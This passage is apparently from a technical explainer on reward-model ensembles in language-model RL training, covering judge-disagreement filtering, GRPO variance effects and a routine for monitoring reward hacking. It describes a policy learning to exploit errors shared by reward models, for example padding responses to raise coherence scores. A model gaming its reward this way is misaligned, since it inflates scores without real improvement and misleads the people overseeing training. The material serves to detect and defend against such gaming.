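Averaging two judges and dropping disputed responses worked better than using the better judge alone, which in turn worked better than averaging without dropping. With whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, however, the policy scored 0.295 with dropping, lower than with either judge alone. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best version of RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not significant across five training runs.

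The results for different thresholds are surprisingly uneven. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the first pair of judges gave these scores:

| Threshold | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 14% of responses may well remove too much information, but it is hard to see why dropping only 2% would lower the score by 0.041 when dropping 5% raised it. Chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation. The confidence intervals for these medical scores come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't account for such differences. The best threshold may therefore not be 0.30, even for these judges.

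RaRE compares raw ratings, so it could also drop responses because of a constant offset between judges. If one judge rated every response 1.3 points lower than the other, RaRE would drop them all, even though the judges ranked them identically. A version for attribute scores should remove offsets and apply the threshold to the composite score.

### Why the share changes during training

The uncertainty share depends on the policy's responses, so a measurement from before training soon goes out of date. For example, if the policy learns to write coherently almost every time, the response variance for coherence might fall from 0.073 to 0.03. The share would then rise from 62% to 80%, even though the residual disagreement between members stays at 0.12.

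GRPO then amplifies the disagreement, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. For a single member's scores, this falls from 0.44 to 0.39, so an error of a given size has 13% more effect. If coherence is the only reward or GRPO standardises each attribute separately, the advantages always have a variance of about 1, and the uncertainty share is the fraction of that variance that depends on which member is used.

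A composite reward delays this problem but doesn't prevent it. The composite share was 5% in the worked helpfulness and coherence tables. It would rise to 47% if the common differences between the four responses shrank to a quarter of their size and the disagreement stayed the same.

Low reward variance also slows learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time policy training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Reducing $V$ to an eighth therefore doubles the bound. The bound applies whether the increase is measured in the true reward or the reward model's. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore still make training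 slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy usually writes.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation counteracts the slowdown, but it enlarges both noise and real differences. $V$ doesn't distinguish noise from real differences either. In the example above, 0.12 of the remaining variance of 0.15 comes from one member's own errors. Training on that member may quickly raise the scores it gives without making the responses more coherent.

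*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that variance in reward helps only when it separates responses that differ in quality. For a prompt asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, a Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, at −19.3, although both answers are correct. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. The paper's method uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty of the scores, groups responses that it can't reliably separate, and gives every response in a group the same reward. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, policies trained on these rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the original scores, and were often much better.

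An ensemble could form the groups instead of dropout, by treating two responses as tied on coherence when the gap between their scores is small relative to the members' disagreement about it. This would remove much of the noise from a group of equally coherent responses. It would not remove a difference that all members wrongly predict, as they might between Djokovic and Farah. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, such as its typical value at the start of training. Learning then slows as the responses become alike, which is appropriate if little is left to learn from that attribute.

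### A monitoring routine

The developer should save about 200 prompts for monitoring and never train on them. At the start and about ten times during training, the current policy writes eight new responses to each prompt, and every ensemble member scores them. With five members, each check needs 8,000 scores. Using the same prompts every time ensures that changes come from the policy. Old responses would get the same scores at every check, because the reward models stay fixed while the policy trains.

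For each attribute and for the composite, the developer records:

- the mean score, response variance, residual disagreement and uncertainty share
- the fraction of responses or pairs that a filter dropped, or the average size of the penalty
- the simple features of the responses described earlier, such as length and lists

The training run can log the mean scores, group standard deviations and lengths at every step with almost no overhead. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to run the next full check early.

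People should compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's at three or four of the checks, and rate some of the responses on each attribute. With one comparison for each of 200 prompts, the policy's win rate at each check has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 5 points. A fall from 60% to 50% between two checks is therefore about two standard errors, enough to justify pausing to collect more ratings.

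The table gives a starting point for acting on the results. No published study appears to have tested such a routine on attribute scores, so the developer should adjust it according to how much harm a bad policy could do.

| Change during training | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Response variance falls, disagreement is steady, human ratings hold up | The policy's responses have become alike on this attribute | Reduce its weight or treat close responses as tied |
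| Disagreement rises and human ratings hold up | The responses differ from the reward models' training data | Label disputed responses and a random sample, then retrain the ensemble |
| The attribute's score rises, disagreement is steady or falls, and human ratings get worse | The members share an error that the policy has learned to exploit | Stop, return to the last good policy and label responses on which members agree |
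| Disagreement rises and human ratings get worse | The scores are no longer reliable on these responses | Stop, then relabel and retrain |
| Disagreement stays high after relabelling and retraining | The backbone or the attribute's definition may be at fault | Take the attribute out of the reward and repeat the earlier tests |

The share would rise in both of the first two rows, so it could not distinguish them on its own. More labels would help in the second case but hardly in the first. After retraining the ensemble, the developer should use it to score the saved responses from earlier checks. Otherwise, a change in the reward model could be mistaken for a change in the policy.

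### What caution costs

Ensemble members often disagree about hard or novel responses, which can be the ones that would teach the policy most. Suppose all five members give 2.0 to each of seven wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, but give an unusual correct solution 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. The correct solution's mean score is 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.79. A penalty of two standard deviations lowers its reward to 1.92, below that of the wrong solutions, so the policy learns to avoid it. Dropping the correct solution does less harm, but the other seven have equal scores, so the policy learns nothing from the problem.

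These losses may be concentrated in certain subjects. The thresholds that worked best for RaRE removed about 5% of the medical responses but 24% of the science responses, although the experiments used different pairs of judges. Liu and colleagues also warn that dropping disputed responses could discard cases where one judge detects a safety problem that the other misses. A developer who filters responses should have people read a sample of the removed responses from each subject. If many of them are good, the filter is too strict or the ensemble needs more labels for that kind of response.

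Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members doesn't protect against errors they all share, and it can make the policy favor those errors over real improvements. In the earlier controlled-edit example, padding a response raised its coherence score by an average of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across members. Suppose a real improvement also raises the score by an average of 0.30, but with a standard deviation of 0.20. Without a penalty, the two changes earn the same reward. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation of the gain, padding earns 0.27 and the real improvement earns 0.10.
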